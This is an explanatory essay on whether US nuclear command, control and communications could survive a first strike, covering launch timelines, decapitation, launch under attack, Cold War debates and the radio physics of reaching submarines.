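# Whether nuclear command and control can survive an attack, and how doubt about it deters

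## What a nuclear command system must do after an attack

Nuclear command and control (often called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state decides to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. A missile in a silo or submarine is not launched until its crew receives a valid order, so a state that loses this system cannot use its weapons, even if they are all intact.

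A nuclear command system faces its hardest test after a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate. The attacked state can launch a nuclear response, called a second strike, only if someone with authority is still alive and knows roughly what has happened, and at least one link to the surviving weapons still works.

More is public about the American system than about any other. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), the physicist and later defense secretary Ashton Carter divided it into command posts, sensors, communication links and the procedures for using them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that maintaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The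 equipment has changed since Carter wrote, but the former Pentagon official John Harvey, in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), found the architecture essentially the same as the one in Carter's article.

### The path of a launch order

Missile flight times determine how quickly a command system must act. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched missile can take less time, depending on how close the submarine can get. Carter gave 10 minutes for a missile launched just off the American coast, while the command-and-control analyst Bruce Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gave 15 for one from a forward-deployed submarine.

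*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline that begins with a Russian missile launch. Within about a minute, American satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust and send the data to several command centers at once. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15. The military wants both kinds of evidence because infrared sensors and radars work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake. An attacker could target the radars, which are at fixed, well-known sites, or the satellites. US intelligence agencies report that Russia and China are developing weapons that could disrupt or destroy satellites. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

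Teams at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organization, and at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, must then judge the warning. By minute 4, they must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. Their command posts are targets too, but this step can also fail without any attack. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at NORAD's command post generated false signs of a Soviet missile launch. Carter wrote that the staff recognized them as false because the signals changed erratically and the world was calm at the time. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Mackenzie Knight-Boyle for *All the King's Weapons* (2025) that confidence in a warning can be very high but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

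If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and try to connect senior advisers in a telephone or video conference. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, in as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. The president then has until about minute 17 to decide. Meanwhile, Washington may be under attack and aides may be moving the president to a bunker or an aircraft, which makes secure communications far less reliable. Blair reported that in exercises and real missile alerts in the decade before 2018, key advisers often failed to join the conference in time, and sometimes none did.

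If the president dies, the law provides a line of successors. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Peter Feaver and Geers doubt that this would help much in a nuclear war, which could kill many of the successors at once or cut them off. They also suspect that at most a handful would be ready to manage such a war.

To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to duty officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. This code only proves the president's identity; the command centers hold the codes that unlock the weapons. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds the attack options. Knight-Boyle also lists communications equipment among its contents, but Blair wrote that it holds none. If Blair is right, the president depends entirely on other communications links to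 give the order.

The Pentagon officers turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a coded text of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that the crews need. They can broadcast it within a minute or two. One warhead on the Pentagon would remove this center, so the United States keeps substitutes:

- an alternate command center not far from Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland;
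- Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska;
- the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post;
- the E-6B, a smaller aircraft that relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles itself.

On paper, the alternate center near Camp David is first in line to take over and the E-4B is second. Blair expected Strategic Command's headquarters to take over in practice, because its staff is always on high alert and better prepared. But that headquarters, in Nebraska, is also a fixed target. An aircraft is hard to hit in flight, but its crew needs several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and a missile from a nearby submarine would arrive in little more time than that. The communication links between these command posts and the forces are also vulnerable. Carter assumed that a major strike would hit radio antennas, telephone switching centers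 and the ground stations that control satellites, and that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would disrupt radio and electronics over great distances.

Finally, the crews must receive the order and carry it out. According to the National Park Service, the two officers at Delta One, a former launch control center for Minuteman missiles, would have heard a coded message over a speaker, checked that it was authentic, and opened a small red safe that held two launch keys. Today five such crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. Missiles in silos can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and those on submarines after about 15. Nobody can recall either after launch. An attack could destroy the silos, or bombers still on their runways. A submarine at sea would probably survive, but the large shore transmitters it normally listens to would not, and its crew would then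 depend on an aircraft to pass on the order.

In Blair's timeline, the American silo missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Firing missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy them is called launch under attack. It works by a narrow margin against missiles launched from Russian soil. But a submarine missile that reached Washington at minute 10 would land just as the head of Strategic Command finished briefing the president. Harvey considered a low-flying cruise missile even worse, since it might give no warning at all, and admitted that "we never adequately solved this problem".

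The alternative is to ride out the attack and answer later. Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy permits this, and Harvey thought the growing share of warheads on submarines had made it a realistic choice. But General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that Cold War planners never accepted riding out an attack and built procedures that pushed the president toward early launch. Waiting removes the rush to decide, but it puts a heavier burden on the command system, which must send its order after the warheads have landed.

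Carter used a simple calculation to show how a chain of fairly reliable steps can be rather unreliable as a whole. It covers a limited Soviet attack, an American reply and a Soviet decision to stop, with eight steps that must all go as intended. Carter gave each step an arbitrary 10 percent chance of going wrong, so the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. The chance that the four American steps all succeed (sensing the attack, interpreting it, getting the order through and carrying it out) is about 66 percent. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the failures would not be independent, since a single explosion could break several links.

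### Positive and negative control

A command system must ensure that crews will use the weapons when they receive a valid order (positive control) and that nobody will use them without one (negative control). Specialists call the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma.

A coded lock, which American engineers call a permissive action link, stops a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if everyone who holds the code is dead. A government can reduce that danger by giving more people the code, but each of them could then misuse it.

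Predelegation, in which a leader gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, raises the same difficulty at a higher level. Feaver and Geers reason that because predelegation has to work when all contact with the leader is gone, the commander must already have everything that a legitimate order requires. That commander could therefore also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability if they pass the ability to use nuclear weapons down to lower-level commanders early in a crisis.

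Some measures strengthen positive control without weakening negative control. In an American missile squadron, a launch requires "votes" from two of the five crews. This rule helps negative control because one crew cannot launch alone, and it helps positive control because the loss or refusal of three crews does not prevent a launch. Extra radio links and spare command posts can also make an order more likely to arrive without making a false one easier to send, but cost is an obstacle. Feaver and Geers judge that a network able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build it at all, whereas predelegation is essentially free. The trade-off is therefore partly a matter of money, and a poorer nuclear state will face it sooner than a rich one.

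### Decapitation

Decapitation is an attack on leaders, command posts and communication links, meant to stop orders from reaching the surviving weapons. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, as well as bombers and submarines, and some of the submarines are hidden at sea. An attacker trying to stop a president from sending an order would have far fewer places to find.

A formula from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* makes the difference plain. Planners estimate the probability that a weapon will arrive at its target as

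PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP the probability that it gets through the enemy's defenses. An attack on silos lowers PLS, one silo at a time. The formula has no factor for the arrival of the order. If it had one, that factor would apply to every weapon waiting for the same order, and decapitation is an attempt to bring it down to zero. In practice an attacker might well try both, and the same handbook lists command centers alongside silos and bomber bases as typical military targets. But killing the other side's leaders has a drawback that Carter noticed: it may leave nobody who can agree to stop the war.

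A state that fears decapitation can respond in four ways. It can build command posts and communication links that survive. It can launch under attack, before the incoming weapons land. It can issue orders in advance, either through predelegation or through a standing order, which tells forces what to do if they lose contact with higher command. Or it can automate part of the chain, so that machines help to send the order when leaders cannot. Strategists call an arrangement fail-deadly if loss of command leads to retaliation.

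None of these offers certainty to the state that adopts it or to its enemy. Carter's advice was to make disruption of the command system difficult, costly and "above all uncertain to the adversary", and many strategists hold that such doubt is itself a deterrent. But in the same year Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, concluded that the weakness of the American system ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. Blair later added that a vulnerable command system puts pressure on its own side to strike first when an attack seems imminent. At issue is whether uncertainty about the order getting through makes a first strike more or less likely, and so whether it weakens or strengthens crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack.

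## The American debate of the 1980s over a strike on the command system

For most of the Cold War, American analysts measured deterrence by counting the weapons that would survive a first strike. *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser 1986) cites an early example, a 1954 study for the RAND Corporation in which Albert Wohlstetter found that a Soviet attack could destroy 85 percent of the American strategic bomber force. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. In the early 1980s a small group of analysts objected that surviving weapons were of little use if nobody could send them an order. John Steinbruner, Desmond Ball, Paul Bracken, Bruce Blair and Ashton Carter all published on the subject between 1981 and 1985.

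New war plans had made the question urgent. *U.S. and Soviet Strategic Command and Control* (Lippold 1989) describes two presidential directives that tasked the armed forces with fighting a long nuclear war and "winning" it by denying the Soviet Union its aims. Such a war would demand far more of the command system than a single act of retaliation. Carter pointed out that bombers and airborne command posts would have to find surviving airfields between rounds of fighting, that batteries in the missile silos would run down once the power lines failed, and that satellites would be lost without signals from the ground. Yet command and control received only about a tenth of U.S. spending on strategic forces.

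### What the critics found vulnerable

In 1978 Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, complained that the technical definition of strategic stability "has not included a critical dimension of strategic capability", meaning command. He published the article "Nuclear Decapitation" in the winter of 1981–82. Ball, an Australian strategist, published "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" in 1981. According to Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), both men thought that building a command system able to survive a large attack was, for practical purposes, hopeless.

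In a passage that Glasser quotes, Ball noted that command systems face every threat that the weapons face, and several more. An enemy can attack them with nuclear or conventional weapons, sabotage them, jam their signals or exploit lapses in communications security. They can fail through human error, natural phenomena or faulty equipment. Economics also favored attackers. Ford gives the example of Sanguine, a planned network of buried antennas and transmitters in concrete capsules for reaching submarines. As the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, it became doubtful that any such network could survive, and the United States canceled the project.

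Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), was more concerned with what might happen before any attack. He warned that nobody fully understood how alerts and command systems would interact in a severe crisis, and that the result could be disastrous. In Glasser's account, each superpower continuously monitored the other's forces and had planned responses to what its sensors detected. A precaution by one side could therefore trigger an alert by the other, which would trigger a further alert by the first, faster than leaders could think it through.

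Blair served as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in Montana and as a support officer for the Air Force's flying command post. Blair (2020) recalls in *Loose cannons* that war games always assumed communications would keep working, while the crews expected them to fail. Soviet warheads could destroy the underground launch centers, and the surviving centers would probably lose contact with higher command. New studies also predicted that within minutes the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a burst of radiation that damages electronics, would leave the pilots of the command aircraft unable to steer. Blair concluded that a few dozen warheads on the right command posts and communications sites could cripple the whole system.

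Ford reports Blair's finding, in his 1985 book, that by the early 1970s the number of American weapons that could survive an attack exceeded the number that anyone could still control "by a factor of two or more". By 1985, Blair wrote, the Soviet Union could quickly overwhelm all the ground-based parts of the American command network. He later reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet system, despite its deep bunkers and buried antennas.

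The Reagan administration accepted part of this criticism. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger conceded in 1983 that earlier strategic analysis had been "blind to command and control", and made repairs a priority. But Blair says that Weinberger confiscated a report Blair had written for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and defied a congressional demand to return it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*, a report by Blair for that office had apparently found the communications system frighteningly vulnerable to decapitation.

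Other experts were less pessimistic. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), who worked on nuclear forces at the Pentagon during the Cold War, cites a longer study by Carter for what he considers the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s. On this assessment, the system would assure massive and devastating retaliation, though it might be less coherent and less effective than planned, especially after a surprise attack. Nobody could settle the disagreement by experiment, and both estimates depended on assumptions about how an attack would unfold. Despite the disagreement, Carter, Ball, Blair and other colleagues wrote a joint report on command systems and crisis stability, with recommendations for the United States to carry out alone or with the Soviet Union.

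### How a limited war could go wrong

Carter drew a tree of eight steps and gave each an arbitrary 10 percent chance of going wrong. At each step, the war either continues as planned or branches off into some other outcome. The calculation helps to distinguish incoherent retaliation from no retaliation.

| What must go as planned | Chance that the plan first fails here | Chance that the plan is still intact |
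|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces carry out the limited attack | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| American sensors show what kind of attack it is | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| American leaders interpret Soviet intentions correctly | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| American forces receive orders to retaliate | 0.073 | 0.656 |
| American forces carry out the counterattack | 0.066 | 0.590 |
| Soviet sensors show what kind of counterattack it is | 0.059 | 0.531 |
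| Soviet leaders interpret American intentions correctly | 0.053 | 0.478 |
| Soviet leaders order their forces to stand down | 0.048 | 0.430 |

The plan's overall chance of failure is 57 percent, but this result depends heavily on the arbitrary failure rate assumed for each step. If each step failed 5 percent of the time, the plan would succeed in about 66 percent of cases, and at 20 percent it would succeed in only 17 percent. To be 90 percent sure of success, a government would need each step to fail no more than about 1.3 percent of the time.

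The tree describes a controlled, limited war in which any departure from the plan is a failure, so the 0.57 is not the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation. Failure at the fourth step comes closest to the lack of response an attacker would hope for, and it accounts for only 0.073. Many of the other failures could mean more destruction. For example, sensors might show a limited attack as an all-out one, or forces might hit more targets than their leaders intended.

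A retired general who had stood next to President Jimmy Carter during an exercise told Blair that Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. That order would almost certainly have brought an all-out Soviet reply. In the tree, this misjudged response counts as a failure, although the United States would have retaliated with far more than the plan required.

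A deliberate strike on the command system would raise the chance of losing the order well above 10 percent, and the same explosions might blind the sensors and kill the leaders. But an attacker still could not tell in advance whether the damage would produce paralysis or an uncontrolled response.

### The case that doubt deters

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how such uncertainty could deter, through what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". An opponent may not believe a government that threatens to start an all-out nuclear war, because carrying out the threat would ruin that government too. A threat to do something that might get out of hand is easier to believe. The opponent has to fear that risk because war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it.

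Schelling wrote about bargaining between governments still in control, but his reasoning also applies to decapitation. After a strike on Washington, the order to retaliate might come from a successor to the president or from a general aboard an aircraft. To rule out retaliation, the attacker would have to be confident that no such person was alive, in contact with the forces and willing to give the order.

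McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the point more broadly in June 1983, in a New York Review of Books essay on the Catholic bishops' letter about nuclear war. Bundy used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that large nuclear arsenals produce simply by existing, whatever strategy governments announce. This caution came from the unavoidable uncertainties of any nuclear war and, in Bundy's view, held as long as each side had weapons it could use even after the strongest possible first strike.

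On this argument, the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, because the damage would be so great. Glasser cites an estimate by Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, that American retaliation could destroy at least 200 major Soviet cities, with about a third of the population and 65 percent of industry. A 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of ten cities, and it is hard to think of a political goal that would justify it.

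The attacker's task is also harder than Carter's tree might suggest. A planned limited war fails if any one of its steps fails, whereas decapitation fails if any one route for the order stays open. Suppose there are ten routes and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of blocking each. If the results are independent, the chance of blocking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so an order still has a 40 percent chance of getting through. Shared weaknesses, such as a pulse that disables several radios at once, would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker would have to know about them and risk its country's survival on that knowledge.

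A recent version of the argument treats rashness as an asset. In a 2019 report that Blair describes, the Pentagon's in-house think tank saw an advantage in the possibility that a president with only minutes to decide would order an excessive response, because Russian leaders could then be less confident of managing the escalation that followed their own first strike. Bundy did not recommend this. Existential deterrence explains why a government might be safe despite an imperfect command system, but it is no reason to keep the system imperfect. Lippold argues, more conventionally, that a robust system deters better because a decapitating strike is less likely to succeed against it.

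### The case that a weak command system invites attack

Steinbruner and Blair, by contrast, doubted that a state with a weak command system met Bundy's condition that it be able to use its weapons after an attack. A strike on the command system with a few dozen warheads might leave every missile and submarine without orders. Blair thought this could tempt an opponent who would never have tried to destroy the whole arsenal.

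As Blair argued, the same weakness also pushes the side that has it toward striking first. Davis imagines an adviser telling the president in a hallway that nobody knows what will happen, but that an immediate attack offers the only chance of national survival and might paralyze the enemy's command system. Such an adviser could recommend attacking without being confident of success, as long as waiting seemed worse.

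Schelling had described how two such fears could feed each other. In a passage that Glasser quotes, a householder with a gun goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he fears the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar has that fear. Schelling therefore supplied arguments to both sides of the later debate, since he held that risk inspires caution but can also cause panic.

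The objection also applies to other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) considers the growing vulnerability of other countries' command systems a greater danger than the faults in the American one. A country that thinks its arsenal is vulnerable may feel compelled to protect it, and its efforts could set off an arms race or even an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. The institute considers these dangers greatest during crises.

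### Striking and waiting compared

A simple calculation shows how doubt can deter at one time and fail to deter at another. Suppose a government must choose between striking first and waiting. If it strikes, there is a chance p that the enemy's retaliation gets through and causes a loss L. If it waits, there is a chance q that the enemy strikes anyway and causes a loss M. The expected loss is pL from striking and qM from waiting, so striking first looks better when qM is larger than pL.

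Glasser quotes an earlier formula of this kind from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder compared the expected losses from an enemy first strike with the damage from retaliation, and assumed that some retaliation would come. The factor p allows for the chance that the order to retaliate never arrives.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a weak enemy command system, with a 20 percent chance of getting its retaliation through, with a strong one that has a 90 percent chance. L and M are both 100 units.

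| Situation | Chance of being struck anyway (q) | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking, weak enemy command | Cost of striking, strong enemy command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Tension | 10% | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Acute crisis | 30% | 30 | 20 | 90 |

In calm times, waiting is far better than striking, even against the weak system, because a strike would carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and remove a danger of only 1 percent. Schelling and Bundy would have expected this. In the acute crisis, the same 20 percent has become the smaller risk, so the doubt that deterred a strike a month earlier no longer does. Only the government's estimate of what the enemy is about to do has changed, since the enemy's weapons and command system are the same as before.

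When the two losses are equal, a first strike starts to look attractive once q exceeds p. A better command system raises p, and so raises the level of fear at which this happens, in this example from 20 to 90 percent. If retaliation were certain and a first strike could not reduce it, q would have to exceed 100 percent, which is impossible. Glasser reaches the same result for invulnerable weapons, but p also depends on the command system, so the orders have to be secure as well.

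A country may lose less by striking first, because its attack may destroy some of the weapons that would otherwise be used to retaliate. In one of Glasser's hypothetical wars, the United States loses 50 million people if it strikes first and 100 million if it strikes second, while the Soviet Union loses 75 million or 90 million. If retaliation is certain, striking first lowers the United States' expected losses when it thinks a Soviet attack is more than 50 percent likely. The Soviet threshold is about 83 percent. If each side believes the other has only a 20 percent chance of getting its order to retaliate through, the thresholds fall to 10 and 17 percent.

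The two probabilities also affect each other. A government that knows its command system is weak can see that the enemy may be tempted to strike, and so raises its estimate of q. If it then disperses its bombers or puts missiles on higher alert, the enemy sees this and raises its own estimate. Both sides can move from the middle row of the table to the bottom one even if neither wanted a war.

The comparison probably makes a first strike look more attractive than it would to real leaders, because most of what it leaves out favors waiting. Nobody knows p or q, and leaders who cannot estimate the odds of national destruction may refuse to gamble at all. Striking first makes nuclear war certain, while waiting, even in the acute crisis, leaves a 70 percent chance that the enemy does not attack. The calculation also leaves out the people whom the first strike would kill, and any moral objection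 to killing them. A government that waits can also negotiate, reassure the enemy or move its leaders to safety, all of which can make an attack less likely or less damaging.

The historical evidence is limited. Davis notes that Soviet leaders doubted an attack would come out of the blue but were prepared to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, as the table would suggest. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, American officials put nuclear forces around the world on alert, and Soviet forces were also going on alert. Blair, then on duty in Montana, received an order to prepare for launch and took out the keys.

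Neither side fired, although by Blair's account a few dozen warheads could have crippled American command that night. The chance of retaliation may have deterred Soviet leaders. They may also have thought an American attack so unlikely that they were never seriously tempted to strike first.

### The pressure to launch under attack

Doubt about its own command system also puts pressure on a government that does not intend to strike first. When warned of incoming missiles, its leaders can give the order at once, while the system still works, or wait and depend on whatever survives. Launching under attack, which Blair and Ford call launch on warning, avoids that dependence. Davis reports a persistent worry that military authorities would press the president to do this in a real attack, because no one could be certain the system would not be paralyzed and because even a successful delayed response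 would be much weaker.

Submarines do not remove the pressure to launch quickly. They could wait at sea for weeks or months, but Blair estimated that the American command network would collapse within minutes or at most hours of a first strike. He therefore thought it unrealistic for either the United States or the Soviet Union to ride out an attack and then retaliate. Both countries built the means to fire quickly. Ford cites reports that in the late Cold War some 90 percent of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of receiving a valid order.

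Supporters of the option to launch under attack argue that it deters, because an attacker who aims at missile silos may hit empty ones, and one who aims at the command system may find that the order has already gone out. Ford stresses that the ability to launch under attack is different from a policy of doing so. American officials kept the ability and declined to rule out using it, apparently because they believed the ambiguity complicated Russian planning. Glasser suggested that a government might even announce a policy of launching under attack without adopting it. But as the strategist Herman Kahn had pointed out, an enemy may suspect that no president would really make such a decision in a few minutes. Glasser also warned that a government that made its threat more credible by improving its equipment would be more tempted to carry it out.

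The case against rests mainly on false alarms. According to Davis, a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, with a report of a large Soviet attack. A second call confirmed the report, but in a third he learned that it was a false alarm. Blair writes that warning crews had three minutes to judge an alarm, but in the two most frightening Cold War incidents they took eight to cancel it, and their superiors fired them for the delay.

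Tension makes a false alarm harder to recognize. Blair used Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising a probability as new evidence arrives, to show that officers weigh a sensor report against what they already expect. Suppose a warning signal is 100 times as likely to appear during a real attack as at other times. If officers had put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100,000, the signal raises it to about 1 in 1,000, and they will look for a fault. If they had put it at 1 in 10, the same signal raises it to about 92 percent. Drawing on Blair, Ford adds that early expectations carry most weight when there is no time to gather more evidence, which is the situation launching under attack creates.

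Even if a warning is correct, the president may make a bad decision, because on Blair's timeline he has only about six minutes, too little to judge what the attacker intends or what kind of response might stop the war. Several senior officials who did not oppose nuclear weapons still disliked launching on warning. Harold Brown did not see it as a long-term solution, and Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, called it "hair trigger and irresponsible". According to Davis, Iklé lost the argument within the administration.

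### A command system that can wait

The main alternative is to build a command system that can survive an attack and still send orders. Such a system raises the enemy's estimate of p in the earlier comparison, and it gives a country's own leaders less reason to act on a warning that may be false. In 1985 Blair proposed that the United States first make sure its system would not collapse under a Soviet strike and could support prompt retaliation, and later aim to delay retaliation by at least 24 hours.

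Whether command posts and communication links can survive depends partly on the size of the attack. Ford accepted that they probably could not have survived the enormous attacks possible during the Cold War, but thought that smaller arsenals had improved their chances. The American war plan reportedly covered about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and only about 2,500 in 1995. In 2010, when Ford was writing, a pending treaty with Russia was to limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. But if a few dozen warheads are enough to cripple a command system, cutting an arsenal from many thousands to 1,550 does not protect it, unless the system also has many more parts that can survive. New growth in arsenals would weaken Ford's case further.

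Ford and Blair disagree about what to do about launch under attack in the meantime. Ford would keep the option but remove the reasons for using it. He argues that if a government gave up the ability to launch quickly, a first strike against it might look less futile, and in a crisis both sides might race to get their missiles ready again. He would add missile defenses so that leaders could respond to a small attack, or a false sign of one, by firing interceptors. Ford concedes that a defense good enough to stop everything could tempt its owner to strike first.

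Blair would end all planning and training for launch under attack, because an option that crews rehearse constantly will shape what a president does under pressure. He would use the minutes after a warning to move the president, successors and advisers to safety. Davis would allow the option only under extreme alert, and even then not as the default.

Ford and Blair disagree about which danger is greater. Ford worries that an enemy might be less afraid to attack if it knew that the United States would always wait to retaliate. Blair worries more that leaders who expect an attack will believe a false warning of one. Both want a reliable command system, which would make their disagreement less important, since a president who was sure of being able to retaliate tomorrow would have little reason to do so within six minutes.

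Blair wanted large numbers of small, cheap satellites, replacements for equipment lost in an attack, and command posts on land and at sea that could keep working for months. The posts would replace the "doomsday" aircraft, which can stay up for only a limited time. He put the cost at $8 billion a year or more, double what he said the United States was spending in 2020. A later Congressional Budget Office projection of $154 billion over ten years comes to about $15 billion a year, though the two figures may not cover the same systems.

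## Carrying the order by aircraft, rocket and radio

From the early 1960s, the United States prepared to send the same order by telephone lines, ground transmitters, aircraft, satellites and, for some years, a rocket, so that at least one link would survive an attack. Each route has a weak point, and the planners bet that no single attack would hit them all.

### What nuclear explosions do to communications

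Blast destroys any antenna, switching center or satellite ground station close to the explosion, even if the attacker was aiming at something else. Around 1960 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force, simulated attacks on AT&T's long-distance telephone system, which carried nearly all American military communications. Paul Baran, a RAND engineer, recalled in *Oral-History:Paul Baran* (2024) that almost all the lines and exchanges survived in the simulations, but missiles aimed at air bases also destroyed a few critical points nearby, and the whole system collapsed.

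The electromagnetic pulse reaches much farther than the blast. When a warhead explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays drive strong electric currents in the upper atmosphere, which give off an intense burst of radio energy. Carter wrote that one explosion several hundred kilometers up could cover the entire United States. Power lines and other conductors pick up the pulse and carry a voltage surge into connected equipment. Engineers can shield equipment, but Carter thought the damage hard to predict because complex electronics can fail in so many ways, and an attacker would presumably have the same difficulty.

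High-frequency (HF) radio, or short wave, fails for a different reason. It normally travels long distances because the upper ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air, bends it back toward the earth. On the way, it crosses the lower ionosphere, which usually contains few free electrons and absorbs little of the signal. Nuclear explosions and the radioactive clouds they leave behind add electrons to this lower layer, which then absorbs the signal and can black it out for a long time.

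Satellite signals must cross the same disturbed air, but they suffer less at higher frequencies, because absorption falls with the square of the frequency f:

absorption ∝ 1 / f²

A signal at 30 gigahertz has 100 times the frequency of one at 300 megahertz, so it loses one ten-thousandth as many decibels to absorption. If a patch of disturbed air weakened the lower-frequency signal by a factor of 10,000, or 40 decibels, it would weaken the higher-frequency one by less than a tenth of a percent. The higher-frequency signal can still drop out briefly because of scintillation, in which parts of the wave pass through regions with different numbers of electrons, arrive out of step and interfere with one another at the receiver.

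High frequencies also make jamming harder. An antenna of a given size focuses shorter waves into a narrower beam, so less of the jammer's noise gets in. Higher frequencies also leave more room to spread a message over many frequencies in a secret pattern, which forces the jammer to spread its power too. Carter thought that without such protection, Soviet forces in Cuba or on ships off the American coast could try to drown out the signals going up to satellites over the United States.

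### Reaching a submarine

Submarines are the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, and also the hardest to reach. Seawater conducts electricity, and a conductor absorbs radio waves. Only extremely low frequency (ELF) and very low frequency (VLF) radio waves and blue-green light penetrate far enough to be useful. For radio, the depth in meters at which the signal has fallen to 37 percent of its strength at the surface is roughly

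d ≈ 250 / √f

where f is the frequency in hertz. Every further d meters cuts the signal to 37 percent again.

| Band | Example frequency | Wavelength in air | Depth d in seawater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF | 75 hertz | 4,000 km | 29 m |
| VLF | 20 kilohertz | 15 km | 1.8 m |
| HF | 10 megahertz | 30 m | 8 cm |

Lower-frequency signals reach deeper underwater, but they need larger antennas and carry less data. To transmit efficiently, an antenna must be about as large as the wavelength, and the number of bits it can send per second is usually only a fraction of the frequency in hertz. Carter noted that an ELF system sending a few bits per minute still needs an antenna many miles across. At three bits per minute, a 150-character message coded at five bits per character would take more than four hours, compared with 15 seconds for a VLF transmitter sending 50 bits per second.

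The Navy built an extremely low frequency (ELF) transmitter in Wisconsin. ELF signals can travel around the world and reach a deeply submerged submarine, but Carter considered the installation extremely vulnerable to nuclear attack. Very low frequency (VLF) radio transmits data fast enough to send a full order, but the submarine has to trail a long receiving antenna within a few meters of the surface, which limits its depth and speed.

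In 1985 engineers were also studying a blue-green laser on a satellite, VLF antennas hanging from balloons, and acoustic beacons on the ocean floor. A submarine could also tow a small buoy to pick up satellite or HF signals. Carter saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mix of such links should be less reliable after an attack than the links to missile silos. Submarines have an advantage because they can still act on an order that arrives late.

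### Aircraft, a rocket and satellites

Most radio above the HF band travels in nearly straight lines, so its range depends on the transmitter's height. An aircraft at 10 kilometers can reach a receiver on the ground about 360 kilometers away. A rocket at 1,000 kilometers can reach one about 3,400 kilometers away, and a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometers up, can cover more than a third of the earth's surface.

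From 1961 the Air Force kept at least one command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board. Because it was already flying, it needed no warning to escape an attack, unlike an E-4B waiting on its runway. The Air Force ended the continuous flights in 1990, and the E-6B later took over the mission. The E-4B lacks the E-6B's ability to launch Minuteman missiles from the air, according to *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026).

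A command aircraft is vulnerable even in the air. Carter listed the dangers of electromagnetic pulse, radioactive clouds, turbulence from thousands of fireballs, dust that would damage the engines, and the limited time the aircraft can stay up. He also feared that the Soviet Union might one day track such an aircraft and steer missiles toward it in flight.

The Navy's relay aircraft fly a mission called TACAMO, short for "Take Charge and Move Out". The crew receives the order from the national leadership and rebroadcasts it to submarines over a trailing VLF antenna. On the E-6B, which also flies this mission, the wire is about five miles long, or roughly half a wavelength at 20 kilohertz. VLF waves travel well over long distances even when explosions have disturbed the ionosphere. But the order reaches a submarine only if someone first gets it to the plane and the submarine has its antenna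 near the surface.

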